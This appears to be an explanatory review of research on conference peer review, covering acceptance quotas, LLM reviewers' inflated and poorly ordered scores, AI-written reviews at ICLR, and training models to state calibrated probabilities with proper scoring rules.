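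In 2026, ICML began using the rankings, but only to find questionable reviews. If the adjusted score differs a lot from the original, the area chair gets a warning and can recruit another reviewer. The warning doesn't show whether the authors rank the paper higher or lower than the reviewers did, which limits what authors can gain by misreporting. The conference is also running a randomised experiment on the effect of longer rankings, with results expected by the end of the year.

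### Quotas

A quota determines how many papers to accept, which none of these corrections does. It accepts a fixed share of the pool, such as the best-scoring 25%. This protects against inflation, because if every reviewer adds a point to every score, the cutoff rises by a point and the same papers get in.

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in discussion with the area chair. A quota can't correct this kind of score inflation because only some papers benefit. Those with the most persistent authors would move up the ranking and push others out.

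A quota, like RADAR's percentile thresholds, passes a fixed share of the pool regardless of the pool's quality. If a conference accepts 25 of every 100 papers, it must reject at least 10 good ones in a year when 35 are good, and accept at least 10 weak ones in a year when only 15 are good. Reviewers' errors add to both numbers.

Quotas are much worse for small batches. If a quarter of all papers are good and a reviewer gets four at random, the chance that exactly one is good is only 42%, so even a reviewer with perfect judgment who had to accept one in four would make a mistake in most batches. The 2014 NeurIPS instructions told reviewers not to adjust their scores to balance high and low ones. In a pool of 20,000 papers, chance changes the share of good papers by only a fraction of a percentage point, so a quota for the whole conference causes errors mainly when the quality of submissions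 really changes.

Restricting who may submit does not avoid these errors. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a rule under which only papers with at least one previously accepted author may be submitted, with the number of acceptances unchanged. The acceptance rate for the best 3% of papers fell from 91% to 84%. The excluded papers were about as good as the rest, so the rule shut out some good papers and weaker ones took their places.

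NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021 and 24.5% in 2025, although the number of submissions more than doubled. Some researchers suspected that the conference had rejected good papers in 2025 for lack of space, but the chairs said that space had played a negligible role and that they had accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. Even without a formal quota, a steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of a steady standard, because reviewers judge each paper partly against the others they see. If the quality of submissions changed, reviewers' standards could change with it and leave the rate the same.

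## AI scoring of conference papers and the missing rejections

Human scores are the best available standard for an AI reviewer of conference papers, even though human committees disagree about many papers. Most studies therefore compare the AI's score with the average of a paper's human scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) did this for submissions to ICLR 2025. The simplest method, asking a model to score each paper, ranked the papers about as well as any other method but rejected almost none of them.

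Their first test used 232 papers, with 30 for each average human score from 2 to 8 and every available paper that averaged about 1, 9 or 10. A paper counted as sound if its human average was at least 6 out of 10. By that rule, 92 papers were sound, a base rate of 39.7%, and 140 were not.

### Five ways of scoring

Huang and Zhou compared five methods:

- Direct scoring: the model reads one paper and gives it a score from 1 to 10.
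- Anchored scoring: the model also sees three similar papers from the previous year, with their human scores.
- Group scoring: the model reads five papers together and scores each one.
- Pairwise comparison: the model repeatedly picks the better of two papers, and the Elo formula from chess turns the results into ratings.
- Swiss tournament: the model again compares pairs, but over eight rounds in which each paper meets others with a similar record.

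The Elo formula first calculates an expected result for paper A from the two papers' current ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A's rating then changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the two ratings are equal, E is ½ and the winner gains 16 points. If A leads by 200 points, E is 0.76, so A gains only 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss. After about ten comparisons per paper, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

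The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A rank correlation of 1 means the model and the human reviewers put the papers in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Average score, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.422 | +2.13 |
| Pairwise (Elo) | 0.410 | +0.67 |
| Group | 0.388 | +1.98 |
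| Anchored | 0.369 | +2.51 |
| Swiss tournament | 0.080 | +0.04 |

Direct scoring and pairwise comparison ordered the papers about equally well, but pairwise comparison rejected far more of them. With the threshold at 6, direct scoring approved all 92 sound papers and 134 of the other 140, a catch rate of 4.3%. Pairwise comparison approved 56 of the sound papers and 47 of the others, a catch rate of 66.4%. The Swiss tournament's average score was almost exactly right, but its order was close to random.

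The model received only titles and abstracts in these tests, whereas conferences expect human reviewers to read the whole paper. Huang and Zhou also tried summaries of the full papers, but the correlations were lower, possibly because the summaries left out too much. A model given the whole paper might rank submissions better.

Direct scoring failed to reject papers because 97% of its scores were between 6 and 8. One submission proposed using article abstracts to map how a scientific field develops. All three human reviewers gave it 1, the lowest score. GPT-4o-mini gave it 7, with a review that described the approach as novel and the method as apparently sound, but the clarity and depth as open to improvement. The model gave the same 7 when also given three similar papers whose human scores averaged 3.7. Scoring the paper in randomly chosen groups of five lowered its score to 5, 4 and 5 in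 three runs. However, group scoring was biased towards papers listed earlier in the prompt, which tended to score higher.

Pairwise comparison's better placement is partly due to stretching its ratings to run from 1 to 10, which guarantees that some papers end up far below 6. Even if every submission were excellent, the lowest-rated one would get a 1. A fair comparison of the methods requires a threshold suited to each method's scores.

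### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold by the average inflation, from 6 to 8.13, would reject all 232 papers, because direct scoring gave no paper more than 8. The model's scores are too close together as well as too high, and subtracting a constant corrects only the inflation.

Huang and Zhou instead chose each threshold by the share of papers it rejects:

1. Find the fault rate, which is the share of papers that the human reviewers put below the bar.
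2. Sort the papers by the AI's score.
3. Place the threshold so that the share of papers below it is as close as possible to the fault rate.
4. Reject every paper below the threshold.

This makes the approval rate match the base rate, so the researchers call the threshold base-rate-matched. No paper changes its place in the ranking.

In the sample of 232 papers, 87 shared the top score of 8, and 53 of those were sound. Approving only those 87 gives an approval rate of 37.5%, close to the base rate of 39.7%. The catch rate rises from 4.3% to 76%, but the true approval rate falls from 100% to 58%.

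Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, shows whether this is an improvement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the new threshold, the AI's verdict agrees with the human score on 159 of the 232 papers, or 68.5%. If the AI had approved 37.5% of the papers at random, it would have agreed on 0.375 × 0.397 + 0.625 × 0.603, or 52.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.685 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526), or about 0.34, compared with 0.03 at the old threshold. Pairwise comparison reached a kappa of 0.27 at a threshold of 6 and 0.23 at its own matched threshold.

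### All 11,513 submissions

The 232 papers had a far larger share of very good and very bad work than a real conference's submissions. The researchers therefore repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini on all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions that had human scores. They averaged three runs of direct scoring for each paper and used 25 comparisons per paper for the pairwise method. For the approval decisions, they left out withdrawn papers. The remaining 8,655 had a fault rate of 59.5%.

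At a threshold of 6, direct scoring rejected 0.5% of the papers below the bar, or about 26 of 5,150. The threshold chosen to match a 59.5% rejection rate was 7.67, the average of two 8s and a 7. The closest achievable rate was 62.4%, because an average of three whole numbers can take only a few values. The table's approval rates and shares of sound papers follow from the published error rates.

| Method and threshold | Approval rate | True approval rate | Catch rate | Sound among approved | Accuracy | Kappa |
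|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, at 6 | 99.7% | 100% | 0.5% | 41% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct, matched | 38% | 44% | 67% | 48% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Pairwise, at 6 | 42% | 46% | 61% | 45% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Pairwise, matched | 40.5% | 45% | 63% | 45% | 55.6% | 0.079 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 59.5% | 0 |

At matched thresholds, direct scoring had a kappa 0.03 higher than pairwise comparison. This difference is small but larger than chance would easily explain. Direct scoring also needed only three model calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for pairwise comparison.

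Direct scoring would have needed a new threshold even with more runs. When the researchers averaged five runs on the smaller sample, the rank correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.48, because averaging cancels some of the random variation. But kappa at a threshold of 6 stayed at about 0.05, because the averaged scores were still inflated.

### The ordering remains weak

Recalibration corrected where the scores fell on the scale but could not improve the ranking of the papers. In the full pool, the rank correlation with human scores was only 0.204 for direct scoring and 0.142 for pairwise comparison. A paper approved by recalibrated direct scoring had a 48% chance of being sound, compared with 40.5% for a paper picked at random. The likelihood ratio of an approval was 1.3, and the verdicts removed about 0.009 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether each paper was sound.

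No method was as accurate as rejecting every paper when judged against the human scores. Recalibrated direct scoring beat that rule by 0.3 percentage points when the researchers used ICLR's actual decisions instead. Accuracy is a poor standard here, since a conference that accepts nothing is useless, but weighting the two kinds of error differently makes the AI only a little more useful. Following the recalibrated scores does the least harm only if wrongly rejecting a sound paper is between 1.1 and about 1.8 times as harmful as wrongly accepting a weak one. Below that range, rejecting everything does less harm, and above it, accepting everything does.

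Recalibration would produce an approval rate close to 38% even from random scores, so the rate can look reasonable to an outsider when the scores carry no information. In the smaller sample, the scores from Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, were close to random. Its pairwise ratings averaged only 0.19 points above the human scores, but the rank correlation was 0.04 and kappa was slightly negative. None of the five methods raised Llama's kappa above about 0.10, even with matched thresholds. The third model, OpenAI's open GPT-oss-120B, reached a kappa of 0.16.

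The method also requires a known fault rate. Huang and Zhou took theirs from the human scores for the same papers, which an organiser hoping to replace human reviewers would not have. They use recalibration to diagnose why a method fails and don't propose it for deployment. An organiser could first have people review a random sample of 400 papers, which would give the fault rate to within about five percentage points. A conference that accepts a fixed quota can set the threshold without knowing the fault rate, but then the approval rate reflects only the number of places.

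For pairwise comparison at a threshold of 6, kappa fell from 0.27 in the sample to 0.08 in the full pool. The base rate was about 40% in both, so it explains little of the fall. In the full pool, 61% of the papers had human averages from 5 up to 7, close to the threshold, where small errors change the verdict. A test on clearly good and clearly bad papers will therefore make a reviewer look much better than it would be in use.

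### One human reviewer for comparison

Huang and Zhou also compared single human reviewers with the average of the same paper's other reviewers. The rank correlation was 0.445 and kappa was 0.341. If a single reviewer rejected 59.5% of papers, this kappa would correspond to an accuracy of about 68%, and 61% of the papers the reviewer approved would be sound. Following this reviewer would be better than accepting or rejecting every paper if a false rejection was between 0.65 and 2.7 times as harmful as a false approval, a much wider range than for the AI.

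Human scores are a noisy target, which limits how well any reviewer can match them. On a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), the reliability of one ICLR reviewer's score is 0.327, and that of an average of about four reviewers is 0.663. The highest correlation a perfect predictor could expect is the square root of the target's reliability:

√0.663 = 0.81

Even a model that perfectly predicted what reviewers' judgments have in common would therefore correlate with the average human score at about 0.81. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.204, a quarter of that. Noise in the human scores prevents any reviewer from reaching 1, but it doesn't explain why the model did so much worse than one person.

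Citations offer a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers' scores. For 126 of the 232 papers, the average human score had a rank correlation of 0.568 with the number of citations, compared with 0.308 for pairwise comparison and 0.238 for direct scoring. Among the accepted papers alone, the correlation was 0.43 for human scores and 0.08 for direct scoring. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation among accepted NeurIPS papers, but the ICLR sample has an unusually wide range of scores, which makes a correlation easier to detect.

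Group scoring had a correlation of 0.38 with citations, and 0.30 after the researchers controlled for the human scores, so it may contain information that the human reviewers missed. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test because it rests on one small sample.

### Asking for a stricter reviewer

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to lower GPT-5-mini's inflated review scores by changing its instructions. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 an average score of 6.86, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. That prompt already told the model to be critical and supplied a reference paper for each possible score.

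For ICLR, the researchers set the bar at 5, low enough that at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters had human averages above it. The model scored 479 of 500 rejected papers and 294 of 300 posters at or above that bar. The likelihood ratio of an approval was therefore 1.02. The low bar is part of the reason, since some of the rejected papers probably had human averages above 5 too. But a bar of 6 would have excluded at most 36% of the rejected papers, because only about 18% of all the model's ICLR scores were below 6.

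The researchers then told the model to act as the most critical member of a leading programme committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. ICLR allowed only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and the model used four of them:

| Score | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 50% | 7% |

The strict prompt lowered the scores a lot without producing many more rejections. If approval required a score of at least 6, the approval rate would fall only from 82% to 80%, because most of the papers that dropped from 8 fell to 6. If it required at least 8, the rate would fall from 50% to 7%.

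The strict prompt also made recalibration harder. ICLR had accepted 49.5% of the papers in this sample, and approving those that scored at least 8 under the ordinary prompt would match that rate almost exactly. Under the strict prompt, an organiser could approve 80% of the papers or 7%, but no share in between, because 73% of them had the same score. Zhu and colleagues give only the distributions of scores, which don't show whether the strict prompt ranked the papers better. Even if it did, so many ties would prevent an organiser from using much of the improvement.

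### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini are old, small models. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested three more capable ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. ICLR had rejected a third of the papers and accepted a third as posters and a third as talks. Each model got the same instructions and scored the papers on the conference's scale, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

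| Reviewer | Median score, accepted papers | Median score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 | 6 |
| Human average | 6 | 4 |

All three models gave accepted papers a higher median score than rejected ones, by the same margin. Gemini's medians were two points higher than the other models' in both groups. With a threshold of 6, Gemini would approve at least half of the rejected papers, while the other two would reject at least half of them. Raising Gemini's threshold to 8 would remove most of this difference. Score inflation thus varies by model, and a threshold that suits one can be wrong for another. The medians don't show how much the scores for accepted and rejected papers overlap, so they can't establish how well any of the three models ranks papers.

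None of the models scored talks significantly higher than posters, though the human reviewers' median scores were 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers became talks.

Other evidence on how well newer models rank papers is mixed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that GPT-5 scored ICLR 2026 papers far higher than human reviewers did, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average human score. If that correlation holds in a full pool of submissions, recalibration would be much more useful than it was for GPT-4o-mini, because the scores would already put the papers in a good order.

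*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker correlation with human scores, 0.15, for reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude that assessed 60 papers from the same conference. With so few papers, the true value could easily be as high as 0.4, but probably not 0.6. The two studies used different instructions and samples, and either could account for part of the gap. Both studies found inflated AI scores. In the smaller one, GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the human reviewers averaged 4.3.

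### Criticism of strong and weak papers

A reviewer's written comments might separate good papers from bad ones even if its scores don't. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM* with five specialised AI reviewing systems and 600 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Their benchmark measures how well a review supports its claims, whether earlier literature backs its comments on novelty, which flaws it finds, whether it puts serious flaws first, and how constructive it is.

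On some of these measures, the AI systems did better than people. Reviewer2 raised 64% of the known critical flaws, and the human reviews raised 31%. The known flaws included those found by people and those found by AI systems, after a language model had checked them against the paper.

Phan and colleagues then compared each reviewer's results for accepted and rejected papers. Human reviews scored about five percentage points higher on critical flaws when the paper had been rejected, and their scores for minor flaws, novelty and the order of criticisms also differed between the two groups. Across all five AI systems, the only significant difference was that DeepReview was slightly better at putting serious flaws first when a paper had been accepted. The researchers conclude that the systems apply much the same standard to papers regardless of merit.

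The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. PRISM measures the share of a paper's known flaws that a review raises. A system that found half the flaws in every paper would score the same on a strong paper and a weak one, even if it listed two flaws in the first and ten in the second. The human reviews also had an advantage because they helped determine which papers the conferences accepted. The finding does suggest that an organiser can't tell from the quality of an AI review whether the paper deserves acceptance. To learn whether the criticism tracks merit, researchers would need to compare the number and severity of valid flaws raised in strong and weak papers.

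### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Many human reviewers already use AI to write their reviews. Researchers disagree about whether this raises scores, largely because they have studied different pools of papers. An earlier analysis of ICLR reviews (summarised by Zhu and colleagues) found that AI-assisted reviews scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found a difference of about 0.25 points for ICLR 2024 and 2025, but practically none among accepted papers.

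These results are consistent once we account for paper quality. The researchers used one human review of each paper to estimate its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the score from that first review was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. The difference nearly disappeared for better papers. NeurIPS and ICML mostly publish reviews only for accepted papers, so someone who studied only those conferences would see no leniency.

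Reviewers who write with AI also seem to correct some of its leniency. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write whole reviews of ICLR 2025 papers, it gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. For papers written without much AI assistance, its scores averaged 1.6 points higher than the human ones. That gap is several times the one between AI-assisted and human reviews.

The same model was strict on a different task. The researchers gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which papers to accept, as an area chair would. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). All 44 were among the 107, so it made no false approvals but rejected 59% of the papers that the conference had accepted. A model's leniency therefore varies with the task, and a threshold set for one task doesn't carry over to another.

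A commercial detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Using these labels, Baumann and colleagues tested how well human and AI reviews each predicted the final decision on 8,015 papers that had both. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the accepted paper ranked higher 82% of the time by average human score and 71% of the time by average AI score.

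Part of this gap may have causes other than the quality of AI reviews. Papers had about four reviews each, most of them human, so the human average usually combined more scores and was less noisy. Area chairs may also have recognised AI-written reviews and given them less weight. Still, 71% is well above chance, and much higher than one would expect if every AI review had scored its paper 6 or 7. Some people who submitted AI reviews may have chosen the scores themselves.

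Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tend to score papers higher after a rewrite that makes mostly stylistic changes and adds no new experiments.

### Reviews without scores

The AAAI conference, another large AI meeting, avoided the problem of thresholds by not asking its AI reviewer for a score. In a pilot for the 2026 conference, the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) write in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system had to produce a short synopsis of the paper, a summary of the review, detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses, and references. It did not make a recommendation or replace any human reviewer.

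The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. It then criticised its draft review and revised it. Each review cost less than a dollar, and the system finished them all within a day.

An AI review without a score can still influence acceptance. In the first phase, each paper had at least two human reviews in addition to the AI review, and senior committee members could consult all of them when deciding which papers should advance. But a person had to judge whether a listed weakness was serious enough to reject the paper, so no inflated AI score could count as a vote for acceptance.

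The organisers received 5,834 voluntary responses from authors and committee members to a survey about the reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews 0.38 points higher for being likely to overemphasise minor issues. Even a reviewer that gives no score must decide which problems to mention, and this system's threshold seems to have been too low for many readers.

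Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether the AI reviews led to better acceptance decisions, which a survey can't show. Testing that would take an experiment in which only a random half of the papers received an AI review.

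## Training reviewers to state honest probabilities

Huang and Zhou had to recalibrate GPT-4o-mini because its scores had no fixed meaning. If a reviewer instead states the correct probability that each item is sound, each user can choose a threshold without looking at the approval rate. Developers can train a reviewer towards such probabilities with a proper scoring rule, under which it gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

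### Scores that reward honesty

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the theory of such rules back to work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971. The two best-known rules are the Brier score, which dates from 1950, and the logarithmic score. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, they are:

Brier penalty = (r − y)²

logarithmic penalty = −log r if the item is sound, −log(1 − r) if it is faulty

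Here r is the stated probability that the item is sound, and y is 1 if it proves sound and 0 if it proves faulty.

Suppose the reviewer believes that the item is sound with probability p. The Brier penalty will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an item has probability p of being sound and the reviewer states r, the expected penalty is r² − 2pr + p, which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The reviewer controls only r, which appears only in the term (r − p)². That term is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the reviewer minimizes its expected penalty by honestly stating p. For an item with a 70% chance of being sound, stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 90% has 0.25 and stating 100% has 0.30.

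The logarithmic score also makes honesty optimal, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A reviewer that states a 100% probability that a faulty item is correct gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Rewarding a reviewer for agreeing with the majority of a panel works differently. Suppose the reward is r if the majority approves the item and 1 − r if it rejects it, and let m be the probability that the majority approves. The expected reward is

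m·r + (1 − m)(1 − r) = (1 − m) + (2m − 1)·r

This is a straight line in r, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. The reviewer should state 100% if m is above 50%, whether it is 51% or 99% sure of the majority's verdict, and 0% if m is below 50%.

This reward also has the wrong target, because it depends on the majority verdict rather than on whether the comment is valid. In Jain and colleagues' study, the judges' majority vote approved 81% of the invalid comments on student programs. A judge that recognised an invalid comment, but couldn't tell whether the others had, would get the highest expected reward by approving it with full confidence. If the Brier score were used with the same majority verdict, the judge would do best to state an 81% probability of approval, which is an honest estimate of what the majority will do but not of whether the comment is valid.

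### Calibration error, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier penalty of 0.21 can come from very different reviewers. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average penalty into three parts:

Brier penalty = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, one groups the items by the reviewer's stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of the group that proves sound. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, so it measures how well the reviewer separates better items from worse ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times the fault rate, so it depends only on the pool.

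The table shows three reviewers judging the same pool of items, 70% of which are sound. The second and third reviewers split the pool into the same two groups. The better group contains 60% of the items, and 90% of those are sound. The worse group contains the other 40%, and 40% of those are sound.

| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
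| 70% for every item | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the better group, 40% for the worse | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the better group, 10% for the worse | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 |

The first reviewer is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular item. The second is equally well calibrated and much more useful. If it approves only the better group, it approves 60% of items, and 90% of those are sound. The third separates the items as well as the second, but its probabilities are too extreme. Its users could correct this by reading 100% as 90% and 10% as 40%, but no such correction could make the first reviewer informative.

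Most of the training experiments report a related figure, the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones. A reviewer can also bring this figure to zero by always stating the base rate, so it needs to appear beside the Brier penalty or a measure of ordering.

### How costs set the threshold

With calibrated probabilities, a user should approve an item when its probability exceeds F / (F + R), where F is the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection. Three users of the second reviewer would then have very different approval rates:

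| Cost of a false approval, relative to a false rejection | Threshold | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 100% |
| Twice | 67% | 60% |
| Ten times | 91% | 0% |

All three are using the same reviewer correctly. A 70% approval quota, chosen to match the share of sound items, would suit none of them. If the pool got worse, more items would fall below each threshold, and the approval rates would drop without anyone having to adjust a quota.

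The Brier score already takes all such users into account. Suppose there is one user for every threshold t between 0 and 1, with each user's losses scaled so that a false approval has a loss of t and a false rejection has a loss of 1 − t. If a sound item gets a stated probability of r, the users with thresholds above r wrongly reject it, and their losses add up to (1 − r)²/2. If the item is faulty, the users with thresholds below r wrongly approve it, and their losses add up to r²/2. In both cases, the total is half the Brier penalty. Other proper scoring rules give some thresholds more weight than others.

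### Models that judge their own answers

Much of the research on training with these rules concerns models that state how sure they are of their own answers. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and models tend to become overconfident.

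Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

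The first term is necessary because a model that answers questions can affect whether it is right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and avoid any penalty. With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more reward even when the first term is included. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule whose penalty has an upper limit. A reviewer of other people's work can't change whether an item is sound, so a scoring rule alone is enough.

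They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often justified. A separate experiment used 15,000 maths problems.

| Task and reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
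| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but the Brier penalties show that most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness got the same penalty as a model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The RLCR model would have had a penalty of 0.235 if it had stated 62% every time, and varying its confidence between answers lowered that by only about 0.025. It did learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. Given one of each, it was more confident in the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained only for correctness.

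Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than asking for more reflection. When the model trained only for correctness had to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with the Brier score, without reinforcement learning. After answering a question, the model completes the phrase "Confidence:" with a number from 0 to 100. It assigns a probability to each of the 101 possible numbers, and training minimises the average Brier penalty across them, weighted by those probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the model minimises its expected penalty by putting all the probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct.

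In practice, a proper incentive did not always produce honest probabilities. After training on HotpotQA, calibration error on that task fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. The proof describes the best possible outcome of training, which a particular run may not reach.

### Models that judge other models' answers

A model that is well calibrated about its own answers may not be a calibrated reviewer, because other models make different mistakes. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) directly trained a reviewer, which they call an explanatory verifier. It reads a question and two solutions, writes out its reasoning and rates each solution from 0 to 10. They trained Qwen3-8B on 3,634 pairs of solutions to 628 maths questions, then added programming problems.

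They report that squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes, so they chose a logarithmic reward instead. The incentive itself can't be the cause, since squared error (the Brier score) makes honesty optimal. The cause may be limited training, because the Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. A reviewer that is 90% sure but states 100% adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty.

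To avoid infinite penalties, they first converted each rating v into a number between 0.1 and 0.9:

probability = 0.1 + 0.08·v

A reviewer that is 70% sure therefore gets the best expected reward by giving a 7.5 rather than a 7, and one that is at least 90% sure gets it by giving a 10. A user who wants to apply a cost-based threshold first has to convert the ratings to probabilities with the formula, and can't use a threshold above 90% because every belief from 90% up gets the same rating.

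Before training, the model gave almost everything a high rating, like the lenient judges in other studies. Afterwards it separated correct from wrong solutions much better, and it could often tell when both solutions were wrong even if they gave the same answer, which a majority vote can't do. But when the researchers added harder programming problems, the ratings bunched around 5. These ratings may have been honest, since a reviewer that can't follow a solution has little reason to rate it far from the middle, but they were useless. The researchers gave the model more room to reason and removed the hardest problems.

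The benefits for problem solving were modest. When the model GPT-OSS-20B used the verifier's feedback to write its final answer, its accuracy rose from 77% to 80% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and from 65% to 71% on the 2025 AIME. Each year's set has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one problem in 2024 and two in 2025. The evidence for better calibration is indirect. It is mainly that the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong solutions widened and the ratings varied less, but both could happen while the ratings remained too high or too low.

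Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, published in November, kept the judge fixed and used it to train another model. Their judge has 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It reads a maths solution and gives the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers ask the question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and average the results. They then adjust the probability with two numbers, a and b:

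adjusted log-odds = a × (original log-odds) + b

They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic penalty. The fitted a was close to 1 and b was −0.56, so the adjustment mostly multiplies the odds by 0.57, turning a stated 80% into 71%.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on 5,584 maths problems, using this judge to supply the rewards. They repeated the training with other rewards and tested each version on 500 different problems.

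| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary language model as judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Reference answers | 76.9% |

Training with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training with the reference answers, but this doesn't show that calibration was the reason. The ordinary judge had the same underlying model and got the same two-number adjustment, so no run used an uncalibrated judge. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges could be due to chance, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. The calibrated judge did give better-calibrated probabilities on the answers that the small model produced during training, with a calibration error of 0.074 compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge.

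### Which scoring rule to use

All proper scoring rules make honesty optimal, but the models they produce may still differ in quality. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) compares five of these rules. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, such as whether two countries would sign an agreement by a given date, using 7,076 questions whose outcomes were already known. The model saw only articles from before the forecast date. They then tested it on 965 other questions, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes".

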